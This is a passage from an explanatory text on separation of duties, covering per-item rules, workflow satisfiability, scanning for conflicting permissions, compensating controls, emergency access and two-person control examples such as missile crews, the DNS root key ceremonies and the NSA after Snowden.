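A per-item rule is a dynamic rule that depends on what each person has already done to a particular invoice, order or file. It can allow one person to initiate and authorise payments, but never to do both for the same payment. Ferraiolo and Kuhn note that the system has to check the user's identity as well as their role, since the role alone would permit both actions.

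The system also needs a history of each item. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988), by the computer scientist Ravi Sandhu, proposes a compact way to keep this history, and his *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) develops it. A transaction control expression is a list of steps attached to an item, with the role that may perform each step. As each step is carried out, the system replaces the role with the name of the person who performed it. Sandhu's example is a voucher for issuing a cheque.

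| Step | New voucher | After approval | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Any clerk | Tom | Tom |
| Approve | Any supervisor | Dick | Dick |
| Issue cheque | Any clerk | Any clerk | Harry |

The steps must happen in this order, and a different person must perform each one. Tom is a clerk, so his role would allow him to issue the cheque, but the system blocks him because he prepared this voucher. He may still issue a cheque for a voucher that Harry prepared. Clark and Wilson had thought such rules too difficult to be more than an optional feature. Sandhu disagreed, because a voucher passes through only a few steps and the system can store its whole history in little space.

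An account, unlike a voucher, may have hundreds of debits and credits, and a company with only a few dozen clerks cannot require a different person for each entry. Sandhu therefore allows changes to an account only as a consequence of a step on a voucher, where the rule already applies. The account also keeps a short history, including who created it, so the system can stop Dick from approving a cheque drawn on an account he created. Purchasing software needs similar links between items. A rule that checks only the invoice cannot stop someone from approving it the day after changing the supplier's bank details.

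Per-item rules also make it easier to cover for absent staff. A supervisor can prepare a voucher while the clerks are at lunch, provided that another supervisor approves it. If no other supervisor is available, Sandhu would let a returning clerk take responsibility for the preparation, so that the supervisor who did it can then approve the voucher. This is risky because, if the clerk signs without reading the voucher, the supervisor has in effect both prepared and approved it.

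*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) classifies the rules that earlier researchers had proposed and adds a new one, the history-based rule. The table applies this classification to Ana, who enters invoices and also wants to approve them.

| Kind of rule | What it forbids | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Holding both roles | Enter invoices but never approve any |
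| Simple dynamic | Using both roles at the same time | Enter an invoice, switch roles and approve it |
| Object-based | Acting twice on the same item | Approve her colleagues' invoices, but not correct a mistake in her own |
| Operational | Holding roles that together cover every step of a task | Enter and approve the same invoice, if somebody else must release the payment |
| History-based | Performing every step of a task on the same item | Perform every step, but not all of them for one invoice |

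Simon and Zurko prefer the history-based rule because it is the most flexible. Its effect depends on how the organisation defines the task. If the task consists of entering, approving and releasing, Ana may enter and approve the same invoice as long as a colleague releases the money. An organisation that considers this dangerous should define entering and approving an invoice as its own task.

The "Chinese Wall" policy, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989, also depends on what a user has already done, but it protects secrets. Suppose a consultancy advises two competing banks and an oil company. A new consultant may open any client's files. Once she has opened one bank's files, she may not open the other's, though she may still open the oil company's. An administrator could not write this as a fixed list of permissions, because the files the consultant must not open depend on which she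 opened first. Simon and Zurko extend the table that Brewer and Nash used into a general record of which user has performed which action on which item, so one system could support both kinds of rule.

The policy limits what the consultant can read, but it cannot stop a colleague from telling her the other bank's secrets. It can also leave a firm short of staff, because if two consultants each work for a different bank, neither can advise a third bank.

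### When nobody can finish the task

Separation rules can be so strict that the available staff cannot complete the work. Suppose three different people must enter, approve and release each payment, but only Ana and Ben know how to do any of these steps. They can split any two steps between them, but one of them would also have to do the third, so the company cannot pay anyone without breaking the rule.

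The general question is whether people can be assigned to all the steps of a workflow without breaking any of its rules. Computer scientists call this the workflow satisfiability problem, and a workflow is satisfiable if such an assignment exists. Each step has a list of people who may perform it. Further rules may require, for example, that different people perform two steps (separation of duty) or that the same person perform both (binding of duty).

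*Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (Karapetyan and Gutin, 2021) gives an example with six steps and eight employees, u1 to u8.

| Step | Who may perform it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the order | u1, u2 | |
| 2. Approve the order | u2, u3 | Not the person from step 1 |
| 3. Sign for the goods | u1, u3 | The same person as step 1 |
| 4. Create the payment | u3, u4 | Not the person from step 1 |
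| 5. Countersign for the goods | u3, u4, u5, u8 | Not the person from step 3 |
| 6. Approve the payment | u5, u6, u7 | Not the person from step 4 |

The lists alone allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 192 assignments, of which 48 also obey the rules. All 48 give steps 1 and 3 to u1, the only person on both lists. If u1 leaves the company, every step still has at least one person who may perform it, but the remaining staff cannot complete an order without breaking a rule. A manager who checked only whether each step had someone to perform it would miss the problem.

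An early choice can also make a satisfiable workflow impossible to finish. The lists allow u2 to create an order, but the rules then require u2 to sign for the goods, which u2 may not do. The company may discover this only when the delivery arrives. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012) explain in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* that software which assigns people during the work must repeat the check before each assignment. The check treats the completed steps as fixed and looks for a way to finish the rest.

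Allowing u2 to sign for goods would solve both problems. The workflow could then be completed with any one employee absent, which the company could confirm by removing each of the eight in turn and repeating the check. Wang and Li, in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, also consider several absences at once and people who leave or return while the work is in progress. These checks are harder because the software has to allow for many possible sequences of absences.

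The same kind of calculation gives the smallest number of people who can complete a workflow. Crampton and colleagues suggest that software developers use it to find out how many staff a customer will need. The result is also the minimum number of people who would have to conspire to push a false order through every step. If all eight employees could perform every step, two of them would be enough. One would perform steps 1, 3 and 6, and the other steps 2, 4 and 5. With the lists in the table, the minimum is three. So the separation depends partly on the lists, and a manager who extends them to cover holidays can weaken it without changing any rule. Letting u2 sign for goods would be safe, because the workflow would still need three people.

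### Why the check is usually practical

Wang and Li proved that workflow satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. It remains hard even when the only rules require different people for certain pairs of steps, because it then includes graph colouring, in which each point in a network must have a different colour from its neighbours. The steps are the points, the rules are the links and the people are the colours. Ana and Ben cannot cover three steps that are all linked to each other, because a triangle needs three colours.

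The hard colouring problems correspond to workflows with many more steps than people, whereas companies normally have few steps and many people. In a workflow with *k* steps and only "different person" rules, any step that at least *k* people may perform can be assigned last, because the other steps occupy at most *k* − 1 people and so at least one candidate is free. The software only has to search the steps with fewer than *k* candidates, which gives at most *k*ᵏ combinations. For six steps that is 46,656, however many people the company employs. Trying all 40,000 of the European bank's users in each of the six steps would mean about 4 × 10²⁷ combinations.

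Karapetyan and Gutin describe a quicker method that first decides which steps should share a person and then chooses the people. Six steps can be grouped in only 203 ways. Most rules can be tested on the grouping alone, because they depend on whether the same person does two steps, not on who that person is. Matching each group to a suitable employee is a standard problem that can be solved quickly.

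Rules about relationships between people are harder. A company may want to prevent close relatives from checking each other's work, because they are more likely to collude. Wang and Li showed that if a workflow can include any such relationship, there is probably no algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the number of steps. Karapetyan and Gutin found that a modest number of these rules is still manageable if each involves only a few people or steps.

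Tests suggest that ordinary workflows are easy to check. *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints* (2016) tests a solver on three workflows from practice, with five, seven and nine steps. The solver handled a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable version of each in less than a thousandth of a second. Few real workflows are public, so researchers mostly test their methods on random ones. In *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015), a specialised algorithm solved all 210 random workflows of 20 to 30 steps, while a general-purpose solver failed on almost 40% of them. By comparison, the real loan process that Bergé and colleagues mention has only 13 steps. Karapetyan and Gutin later showed that general-purpose solvers do much better when the problem is written in terms of groups of steps. Computing time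 is therefore rarely a good reason to skip the check.

### Choosing a rule

The right kind of rule depends on how the harm would happen.

| Risk | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| One person could do harm and destroy the evidence, for example by copying model weights and deleting the access logs. | A static rule that forbids anyone to hold both permissions |
| One person could enter and approve a false invoice, but the office is too small to give each duty its own staff. | A per-item rule |
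| The possible gain is large enough to tempt two colleagues to collude. | A policy with *k* = 3, and roles narrow enough that no two of them contain every permission |
| An intruder or malicious program could take over a session. | A session rule, alongside a rule against fraud by the user |
| Someone could use one client's secrets to help a competitor. | A Chinese Wall |

Per-item rules work only if the system can identify the item and nobody can alter its history. They suit invoices and orders, which pass through a known series of steps. They work poorly for log deletion because one deletion can remove the evidence about thousands of items, including the history the rule depends on. A static rule is safer there, even if it requires another member of staff.

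An organisation should check that its separation rules still let staff finish their work, including when someone is away. Sandhu warned that people will try to get round security controls that stop them from doing their jobs.

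## Finding people who hold conflicting permissions and resolving the conflicts

A rule set lists dangerous combinations of permissions. To find the people who hold them, an organisation has to compare the rules with what its staff can actually do. This comparison, or scan, usually produces a long list, and somebody has to decide what to do about each entry.

### The scan, step by step

A scan collects access grants from every system, links the accounts that belong to each person, and works out what that person can do. It then compares those permissions with the rules, merges duplicates, and ranks the remaining conflicts.

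```
for each system:
    grants += export(system)              # check that nothing is missing
for each account in grants:
    person = owner(account)               # no owner? put it on a separate list
    held[person] += expand(account)       # groups, roles, inherited rights
for each person and each rule:
    if held[person] covers every duty in the rule:
        results[person, rule] = matching permissions   # one entry, many matches
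drop results where the duties never concern the same asset
sort results by severity, then by actual use
```

The export has to be complete, because the check will miss any conflict that involves a missing grant. Compact's *The lessons learned from did-do analytics on SAP*, an article for IT auditors, recommends counting the rows in the source table before and after copying it. If the source table had 100 rows before and 102 after, a copy with 101 is probably complete, since people were adding records during the copying. At the development bank that Pandya describes, staff prepared 11 files by hand to load the data into SAP's scanning product, and some entries were wrong.

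The expansion step turns grants into effective permissions, which are everything a person can do through all their accounts, groups, roles and inherited rights. Suppose Tom has no direct access to the payment system, but his project group belongs to a finance group that can release payments. A list of direct grants would not show that Tom can release payments.

Microsoft notes that its business software does not check for conflicts when users get their roles through groups in Active Directory, the staff directory that many companies use. A company that grants most of its access this way could get a report showing no conflicts even if many of its staff held conflicting permissions.

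Comparing permissions can also flag conflicts that don't exist. ISACA warns that a company may have customised its SAP system so that a user who appears to have access to the program for creating suppliers can no longer create one. SAP also lets administrators switch off authorisation checks altogether, which makes comparing people's assigned permissions pointless.

Access administrators can grant themselves any permission, so they technically conflict with almost every rule. Reporting them once, in a separate list, is more useful than listing them under each rule, which would make the other results hard to find.

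### Joining accounts to people

Suppose Priya works in a company's treasury and also helps maintain its purchasing software. She releases payments from her ordinary account, p.shah. Her administrator account, adm-07, can change suppliers' bank details. Neither account has conflicting permissions on its own, so a scan that treats each account as a separate person reports nothing. If the scan links both accounts to Priya, it shows that she can replace a supplier's bank details with her own and send the next payment to herself.

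Good security practice makes this problem more common. DWP's *Security Standard* (2026), which governs administrator access at the UK Department for Work and Pensions, forbids staff from using privileged accounts for everyday work. Administrators therefore need at least two accounts each, with their permissions divided between the accounts.

The safest key for joining accounts is one that belongs to the person, such as a personnel number. Names and email addresses are less reliable. Matching on names can join the accounts of two different J. Smiths and create a false conflict, which somebody will probably notice. It can also fail to join one person's accounts, which hides a real conflict, and nothing in the report shows that it is missing. At Pandya's bank, the inconsistent user names at least caused loading errors, which the team could correct.

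Accounts without a known owner should therefore stay on the list as unresolved. DWP requires a central register of every credential a privileged user has, and an accountable owner for each shared account. The scan should include everyone who can use a shared account, not just its owner. If five people know the password, all five have its permissions. For accounts that software uses, the scan should also include who can control the software.

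Software that checks for conflicting permissions may not combine a person's accounts by default. On an SAP forum, Sarah (2016) asked how to check staff's standard accounts together with the "firefighter" accounts they used in emergencies. Another user replied that the product could do this if she selected an extra option. She also wanted to know whether two colleagues' combined permissions conflicted, but the product had no direct way to check that. A company whose policy requires three people for a task would need a separate calculation to check pairs of staff.

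### Checking before and after a grant

An organisation can run the same comparison before it grants access. The software adds the requested permission to those the employee already has and compares the result with the rules. If the request would create a new conflict, the software blocks it or warns the approver. DWP requires this kind of check on every application for a privileged account, and gives the example of someone who could both create and authorise payments.

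Blocking the assignment suits the most severe conflicts. A warning is more flexible, but its value depends on who can override it. In Microsoft's software, an administrator who tries to assign conflicting roles receives an error message and must then deny or allow the assignment. If the same administrator decides both to assign the roles and to allow the conflict, the check will prevent mistakes but not deliberate abuse, so someone who owns the rule should decide whether to allow it.

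Checking for conflicts before granting permissions is usually better than finding them afterward, because nobody ever holds the conflicting combination. GAO put more emphasis on preventive controls when it revised its standards for federal agencies in 2025. But the check covers only the changes that pass through it. Microsoft's *Identify and resolve conflicts in segregation of duties*, a guide to an older version of its software, warns that a new rule can put existing assignments in conflict, so administrators have to check everyone again after adding a rule.

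| Event | Check before the grant | Periodic scan |
|---|---|---|
| An employee requests a permission that conflicts with one she has. | Can block it | Finds it only after she has held both |
| An administrator adds a permission to an existing role. | Misses it, unless role changes also need a check | Finds everyone the change affects |
| The organisation adds a rule. | Misses people who already hold the combination | Finds them |
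| An administrator grants access directly in an application. | Misses it | Finds it if the scan covers that application |
| An administrator gives himself a permission for an hour. | Misses it if he avoids the request system | Misses it, unless the scan also reads the history of grants |

Software can also miss a conflict between two new requests. If Maria asks for supplier maintenance and payment release on the same day, and the software compares each request only with the permissions she already has, both will pass. The check should also include her pending requests.

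The interval between scans determines how long an unnoticed conflict can last. DWP requires a review of privileged accounts every 90 days, or when it learns of a change, and allows five working days to correct what the review finds. A conflict that arises unnoticed the day after a review could last about three months. A daily scan would shorten this, but if an administrator held a conflicting permission for only an hour between scans, only the log of permission grants would show it.

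It is worth running a separate scan for conflicting permissions when employees change jobs. Ferroni found that conflicts arise most often when someone creates or changes a person's account and gives it two conflicting roles. An employee who moves to another department may also keep the old role for a while to help with the handover, which is reasonable if the arrangement has an end date.

### Who could do it and who has done it

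An ordinary scan shows who could commit the harm, but the organisation's business records can show who has used both permissions and whether they used them on the same item. A clerk who has entered some invoices and approved others has used both. If he entered and approved the same invoice, he has done what the rule was meant to prevent, although he may have done it honestly.

Compact describes how auditors make this distinction in SAP. The simplest source is the system's record of which programs each user has started. SAP usually keeps this record for only two or three months. It also doesn't show what the user did in a program, so somebody who opened a payment program out of curiosity looks the same as somebody who used it to send money.

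Transaction records are better evidence. One analysis finds users who have created some documents and approved others. A stricter one matches the document numbers and reports only users who did both to the same document. This takes more work because SAP stores the two actions in different tables and records creation separately from changes. Finding users who maintained a supplier and also entered its invoice, for example, takes eight comparisons.

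An auditor examining June should also download records from before and after that month. If an employee changed a supplier's bank details in April and paid that supplier in June, the payment will look harmless in June's records alone. Compact recommends including at least the previous three months of changes to supplier records, or even the whole previous year. Later records are needed because somebody may approve a June invoice in July.

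Some matches matter more than others. Changing a supplier's telephone number carries little risk, but changing its bank account carries a lot. Compact suggests reporting both how often a conflict occurred and how much money it involved. A thousand cases worth €1,000 in total may not matter, whereas one case worth €1 million needs an investigation.

These records can also reveal conflicts that the ordinary scan missed. If Compact's auditors find that someone entered and approved the same order through a program the rule set does not list, the rule set is incomplete. If an automatic system account appears to have both entered and approved an order, the auditors need to find out whether a person started the process in another application.

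### From 2,000 matches to six cases

In an invented example, a company scans its staff's permissions and gets 2,000 matches. Each match consists of one person, one rule and one pair of technical permissions that breaks that rule.

| Stage | Left | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw matches | 2,000 | |
| Person-and-risk pairs | 180 | The company merged all the matches for the same person and the same harm. |
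| Pairs within scope | 70 | It removed 110 pairs in which the two permissions concerned different assets. |
| Both permissions used in the past year | 25 | In the other 45 pairs, the person had not used both. |
| Both used on the same item | 6 | In the other 19 pairs, the person had used them only on different items. |

The first reduction loses no information about risk, since all the merged matches describe the same person and the same possible fraud. The company should still keep the individual matches in the entry's details, because removing one way of changing a supplier's record leaves all the others.

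The second reduction is riskier. Ferroni warns that two assets that seem different may be the same, as when two subsidiaries share a supplier's bank details. In that case, the company has excluded a real conflict. It would be sensible to record a reason for each of the 110 exclusions and have somebody outside the team check a sample.

The six remaining cases need investigation first, but they are not necessarily fraud. Compact points out that the organisation gave these people the permissions, may have trained them to do both tasks and may never have told them that the combination was a risk. The investigator should look at the item, for instance by asking the supplier whether it sent the invoice and received the money.

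Closing the other 64 pairs would be a mistake, because evidence of actual use shows how much harm may already have happened but does not restrict what people can do next. Compact suggests that such evidence can mitigate an alarming scan, such as one showing that 2,000 users could create both an order and its invoice when only one had done so. But the other 1,999 could still do both tomorrow, and an intruder who takes over any of their accounts gets both permissions. The 19 pairs in which people used both permissions on different items are a particular concern because, as Compact notes, someone who can do this can often use both on the same item.

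A lack of recorded use is even weaker evidence when one of the permissions lets its holder alter the records. If an engineer can copy model weights and delete the access logs, the organisation would see an empty log whether or not he had copied them.

Unused conflicts are also the easiest to fix. In the 45 pairs where the person has not used both permissions, the company can usually remove one without disrupting anybody's work. Compact expects most of these users would never notice.

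### Choosing a remedy

Removing one of the conflicting permissions is the best remedy because it ends the conflict and needs no further attention. The organisation should normally remove the permission that the person uses less. It then has to run the comparison again, since the person may still have that permission through another role or group. It should also check that the remaining staff can finish the work, even when somebody is on holiday.

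**Splitting the role** can help when a single role contains both permissions, because everybody who receives it has the conflict. If 30 people hold a role that covers both supplier records and payments, dividing it in two can resolve 30 conflicts at once, provided that nobody receives both new roles. The work itself may also need to change. In the purchasing process that Ferroni analyses, one department prepares orders and sends them to suppliers. He suggests that the employee who requested the goods should sign the order before it goes out.

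**Temporary access shortens the conflict.** DWP requires "just-in-time" access instead of permanent administrator access wherever this is technically feasible. Staff receive just-in-time access for a particular task and then lose it. If a developer needs to install software on the live system for two hours a month, temporary access reduces the time he holds the conflicting permissions from 8,760 hours a year to 24. But he can still write a malicious change beforehand and install it during those two hours, so somebody else needs to examine what he installs.

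If the same person must keep both permissions all the time, the system can require **two-person approval**, so that a colleague has to agree before the more dangerous permission takes effect. This remedy comes after those that remove the conflict altogether because it interrupts two people instead of one.

**Accepting the conflict with a compensating control** is the last option. The University of Colorado (2008) gives two reasons in its procedure for staff with conflicting access: compensating controls generally operate after the transaction, and investigating an error and recovering the loss takes more resources than preventing it.

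The university's procedure for purchasing, for example, requires a named reviewer either to examine the department's detailed accounts each month or to periodically check the documents behind a sample of the employee's transactions. The reviewer may not delegate the review and must record that it was done. For journal entries, which are direct changes to the accounts, the university automatically sends the reviewer a monthly report of the entries that staff made using conflicting access. The reviewer must look at the supporting documents for every large entry.

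Sampling saves time but makes detection less likely. If the reviewer checks a random third of transactions, a single false payment has a one-in-three chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one of three false payments is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The university gives the examples of checking the first transaction in each account or every third transaction. An employee who knows the pattern can keep a false payment out of the sample, so a random selection would be safer.

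A compensating control also has to be independent of the person it covers. The reviewer needs a report that the employee cannot edit, and must know enough to recognise a strange transaction. If a manager signs 12 monthly reports without reading them, the control has not worked, even though every report is signed.

These controls also take a lot of work in large numbers. Ferroni's 2016 project listed more than 80 potential conflicts and the compensating controls for each. If each conflict needed a monthly review, there would be more than 960 reviews a year, whereas removing a permission takes effort only once.

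### Recording an exception

When an organisation accepts a conflict, it should write down who is responsible, why the conflict is necessary, what control replaces the separation and when the exception expires. This invented record covers an employee in a small branch office.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Leila can change suppliers' bank details and release payments for the branch. |
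| Harm | She could send a supplier's payment to her own account. |
| Reason | The branch has two finance staff and the other is on leave for four months. |
| Owner | The group's head of finance, who approved the exception |
| Control | A head-office accountant confirms every change of bank details with the supplier before the next payment run, using a report Leila cannot edit. |
| Evidence | The accountant's signed and dated notes of each call |
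| Expiry | The day the colleague returns, and no later than 30 June. The software then removes the right to release payments. |

Official guidance requires much of the same information. GAO's current audit manual, *FISCAM* (2026), tells auditors to check that somebody has recently reviewed the exception and properly approved it. The record should describe the state of the compensating controls and the effect of the exception accurately enough for senior managers to judge the remaining risk. DWP keeps exceptions to its standard on a risk register and requires staff to present them before deploying a system.

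When an exception expires, the conflicting permission should be removed automatically, so that somebody has to justify the exception again. A reminder is easy to ignore, and the same manager may renew the exception every year without reconsidering it. The exception should also end early if the control it depends on fails. If the head-office accountant stops making the calls in March, Leila should not keep both permissions until June.

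### Teams too small to separate duties

A small team may be unable to divide its work fully. COSO, the American committee that publishes a widely used framework for internal control, tells managers to develop alternative controls where separation is not practical. GAO gives supervisory review and later monitoring of the logs as examples of such controls for organisations with limited resources. The University of Colorado requires at least two people to take part in every financial transaction, and allows exceptions only in rare cases, with a written waiver from the campus controller.

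Two people can still separate duties to a large extent if they divide the work carefully. Ferroni suggests that one person may both hold an asset and record it, as long as someone else independently authorises or verifies the work. In a two-person finance office, Leila could make payments and maintain the ledger while Omar approves invoices and reconciles the bank account.

Omar must then compare the bank statement with his own list of approved payments, because Leila could have disguised a theft in the ledger. Leila should check each approved invoice against those she has already paid, in case Omar approves one twice.

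If only one person does the work, the second person has to come from outside the team. Ferroni gives the example of a parent company that authorises its subsidiary's investments. A small charity could have a trustee receive the bank statements directly from the bank. The trustee would only need to know which payments the charity had agreed to make, not how to use the accounting software.

The same approach works for technical staff. If a company has only one system administrator, it can send a copy of the logs to an outside firm, where he has no authority to have them deleted. He can still misuse his access, but he cannot remove all the evidence.

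### Emergency access

During a serious incident, the person who normally approves access may be asleep, or the approval system may have failed. Emergency access, also called break-glass or firecall access, is a pre-arranged way to bypass normal approval in such cases. GAO distinguishes it from temporary access, which goes through the usual procedure. An organisation may activate an emergency account without that procedure because there is no time for it.

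GAO tells auditors to look for a policy that defines when staff may use emergency accounts and what they may do with them. Auditors should also look for a complete list of authorised users and procedures for requesting, approving and disabling the access. They should examine a selection of actual uses too, because even a good policy doesn't show that staff followed it. DWP treats break-glass access as a last resort and requires a time limit on emergency privileges.

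Microsoft recommends that customers of its Entra login service keep at least two emergency accounts, for use only when normal administrator accounts do not work. Its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* suggests giving the second account a different login method, such as a physical key in a secure place, so that one failure does not disable both. Any login, password change or role change on these accounts should trigger an urgent alert. The organisation should review every use, test the accounts every three months, and replace their credentials every 90 days or as soon as relevant staff leave. Without the tests, it may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired.

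Emergency accounts complicate the scan because they usually have almost every permission. Counting those permissions as held by everyone authorised to use the accounts would put each of those people in conflict with nearly every rule, but leaving the accounts out would hide that these people can get around the separation of duties. A separate section of the scan report avoids both problems by listing who can use each account, when they last used it and who reviewed that use.

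The reviewer should not be one of the authorised users, and the emergency account should not be able to erase the record of its own use. Frequent use is also a warning sign. If engineers use the account every week to restart the same server, they need a narrow permission to restart it, and the organisation should reserve the emergency account for real emergencies.

### Testing the scan

If a scan finds few conflicts, access may be well organised or the scan may be missing most of them. To find out which, the organisation can plant some conflicts and count how many the scan finds. The contents list of NIST's catalogue includes a related control, SI-4(9), for testing monitoring tools.

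Suppose that internal audit plants 20 conflicts without telling the team that runs the scan. This example is also invented.

| Type of planted conflict | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Both permissions granted directly to one account | 5 | 5 |
| One permission inherited through a group | 5 | 4 |
| Permissions divided between an ordinary and an administrator account | 5 | 1 |
| Permissions in two different systems | 5 | 4 |
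| Total | 20 | 14 |

The scan found 70% of the conflicts but missed four of the five that required it to join two accounts, so the company should correct its list of account owners first. If the company had planted 20 simple conflicts of the first type instead, the scan would probably have found them all, and the company would not have seen the problem.

A scan that finds all 20 planted conflicts may still miss real ones. If it missed 14% of conflicts at random, it would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. The planted conflicts may also be easier to find than the real ones, because auditors can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Transaction records provide a second test that doesn't depend on what the auditors thought to plant. Anyone who has entered and approved the same invoice had both permissions at some point, so the auditors can check whether the scans from that time listed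 that person.

The auditors should also plant some near misses, which are permission combinations that resemble conflicts but are allowed, to count false alarms. They should measure how long the organisation takes to remove each planted conflict after the scan reports it. The test accounts must be unable to log in, and the auditors must delete them afterwards so that the planted conflicts don't remain in the system.

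## Requiring a second person to approve

When an employee has to keep a dangerous permission, two-person approval can still prevent him from using it alone.

NIST's catalogue calls this "dual authorization" and lists it as AC-3(2), an addition to its basic control on access. The organisation chooses which commands or other actions need approval from two authorised people, and its systems must refuse to run them with only one approval. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion less likely. It also advises organisations to consider the danger of delay where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

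Often an action is dangerous but reversing or stopping it is not. Sending a confidential file outside the company might need two people, but anyone on duty should be able to cancel the transfer alone. If the dangerous action may itself be urgent, the organisation also needs emergency access.

### Missile crews

Two officers staff each launch centre for the US Minuteman nuclear missile. When a launch order arrives, both compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. The officers then insert two keys in the control panel and turn them at the same time. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, so an officer who stole the other's key still could not turn both at once. A crew in another launch centre must also verify the order and turn its own keys.

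The US Air Force applies a similar rule to people who work near nuclear weapons. It designates certain areas as no-lone zones, which nobody may enter alone. Both people must know the task, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other, so a guard who does not understand a technician's work does not count as the second person.

The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and launch crews check only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. A company has the same gap if two engineers must approve every copy of a file but one executive can tell them both to approve.

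### The key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The domain name system, the internet's directory, translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged entries, and the chain of signatures starts from a single key for the root zone, the top of the directory. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key at sites in California and Virginia. It stores the copies in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it.

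Four times a year, staff and outside experts normally meet at one of the sites to sign the next three months' material. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs these ceremonies, divides the work among several roles.

| Role | What the person controls | What the person cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The ceremony, and a guard key needed for every deposit box | Enter the ceremony room or the safe room |
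| Internal witness | The formal statement that everyone followed the script | Enter either room |
| Equipment safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the modules | Reach the safe without escorts |
| Credentials safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | Reach the safe without escorts, or open a box |
| Crypto officer (seven per site) | The second key to one deposit box, which contains a smartcard | Open the box without the guard key, or activate a module |
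| System administrator | The codes that program the door system | Enter either room |

A signing ceremony needs at least nine of these people, including two witnesses and three crypto officers. Any three of the seven officers can activate the module by inserting their cards one at a time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to stay while the module is active. It also sets and publishes a single PIN, 11223344, for every card. The protection comes from locking the cards in separate boxes, so a secret PIN would add little.

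The participants also check what they are signing. Before the ceremony, staff calculate a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The requesting organisation's representative can read the hash aloud over a loudspeaker phone for the participants to compare. Alternatively, the signing software can verify a link to the previous request.

The ceremony room and safe room have a "dual occupancy" rule, under which the conditions for entering also apply to staying inside. Otherwise, two people could enter together and one could leave the other alone with the equipment. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025), the people who escort the system administrator to the door system are not allowed to hold the codes that program it. The administrator has the codes but cannot reach the system without the escorts.

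The independence of the people involved matters as much as their number. The crypto officers do not work for ICANN or for Verisign, its partner in managing the root zone, so no manager at either organization can order them to take part. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that careless vetting would undermine multi-person control, and requires background checks at least every five years.

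### When the officers could not travel

Dispersing the officers around the world makes collusion harder, but it also makes it difficult to gather them in one place. In April 2020, the pandemic threatened the next ceremony. According to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), only three of the seven officers for the Virginia site lived in the United States, and one of them could not attend on the chosen date. Without new signatures, the checks would have begun to fail in July, causing widespread outages.

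ICANN arranged a key signing ceremony with only seven people in the building. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the credentials normally held by outside officers went separately to different employees near Los Angeles for this one ceremony, and the officers took part remotely. The safeguards were the video stream, the auditor and the officers watching from home. The group planned to produce nine months of signatures so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

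The current fallback is more drastic. If the officers are unavailable and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the event and drill open the deposit boxes. Because the PIN is public, a ceremony administrator, a witness and the two safe controllers could apparently use the key together without any outsider. If those four conspired, the officers' locks would mainly provide evidence, since the drilled boxes would be left behind. The four would also leave entry records, and the monitoring company treats any unannounced entry as an intrusion.

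Publishing the records lets other people look for such evidence. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the computer logs for the ceremony of 12 November 2026.

### The NSA's rule after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor and system administrator, had copied from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, soon promised a two-person rule, but he described it differently from week to week.

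On 18 June, Alexander told a congressional committee that the NSA was "working to come up with a two-person rule", according to testimony quoted by Briskinfosec (2013). Five days later, he listed "a two-man rule" among measures the agency was "now putting in place", according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). By July he was saying that the agency had implemented it. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security specialist Schneier (2013), quotes a news report that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that only a two-person team could enter the server rooms. Alexander said there were about 15,000 sites to fix.

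These are separate rules, one about data and one about doors. The door rule alone would not stop an administrator from copying files over the network at his desk.

The best public evidence concerns physical access. In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of seven of the 40 security measures the NSA adopted after the leak. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 were complete. The auditors found that the agency had fully implemented two of the seven, partly implemented two and not effectively implemented three. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the two partly implemented measures. The auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited. Government Executive (2017) later listed two-person access among the steps the agency had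 implemented, which overstates the result.

The auditors blamed the lack of an overall plan. NSA officials replied that the breach had required urgent action. The agency had also failed to reduce the number of privileged users, which makes a two-person rule more work because there are more people to supervise. By contrast, Route Fifty reported that the technology company Unisys had cut its Microsoft administrators from more than 100 to fewer than 15.

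The NSA's inspector general also found that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms. Sophos reported this finding as of March 2018, Defense One (2019) reported it again, and it was still outstanding in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022). Because the reports track outstanding recommendations, the repetition shows that the agency had not finished the work more than eight years after announcing it, but not how many rooms were affected. None of these reports establishes whether administrators ever needed a colleague present to move data.

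### A software approval, step by step

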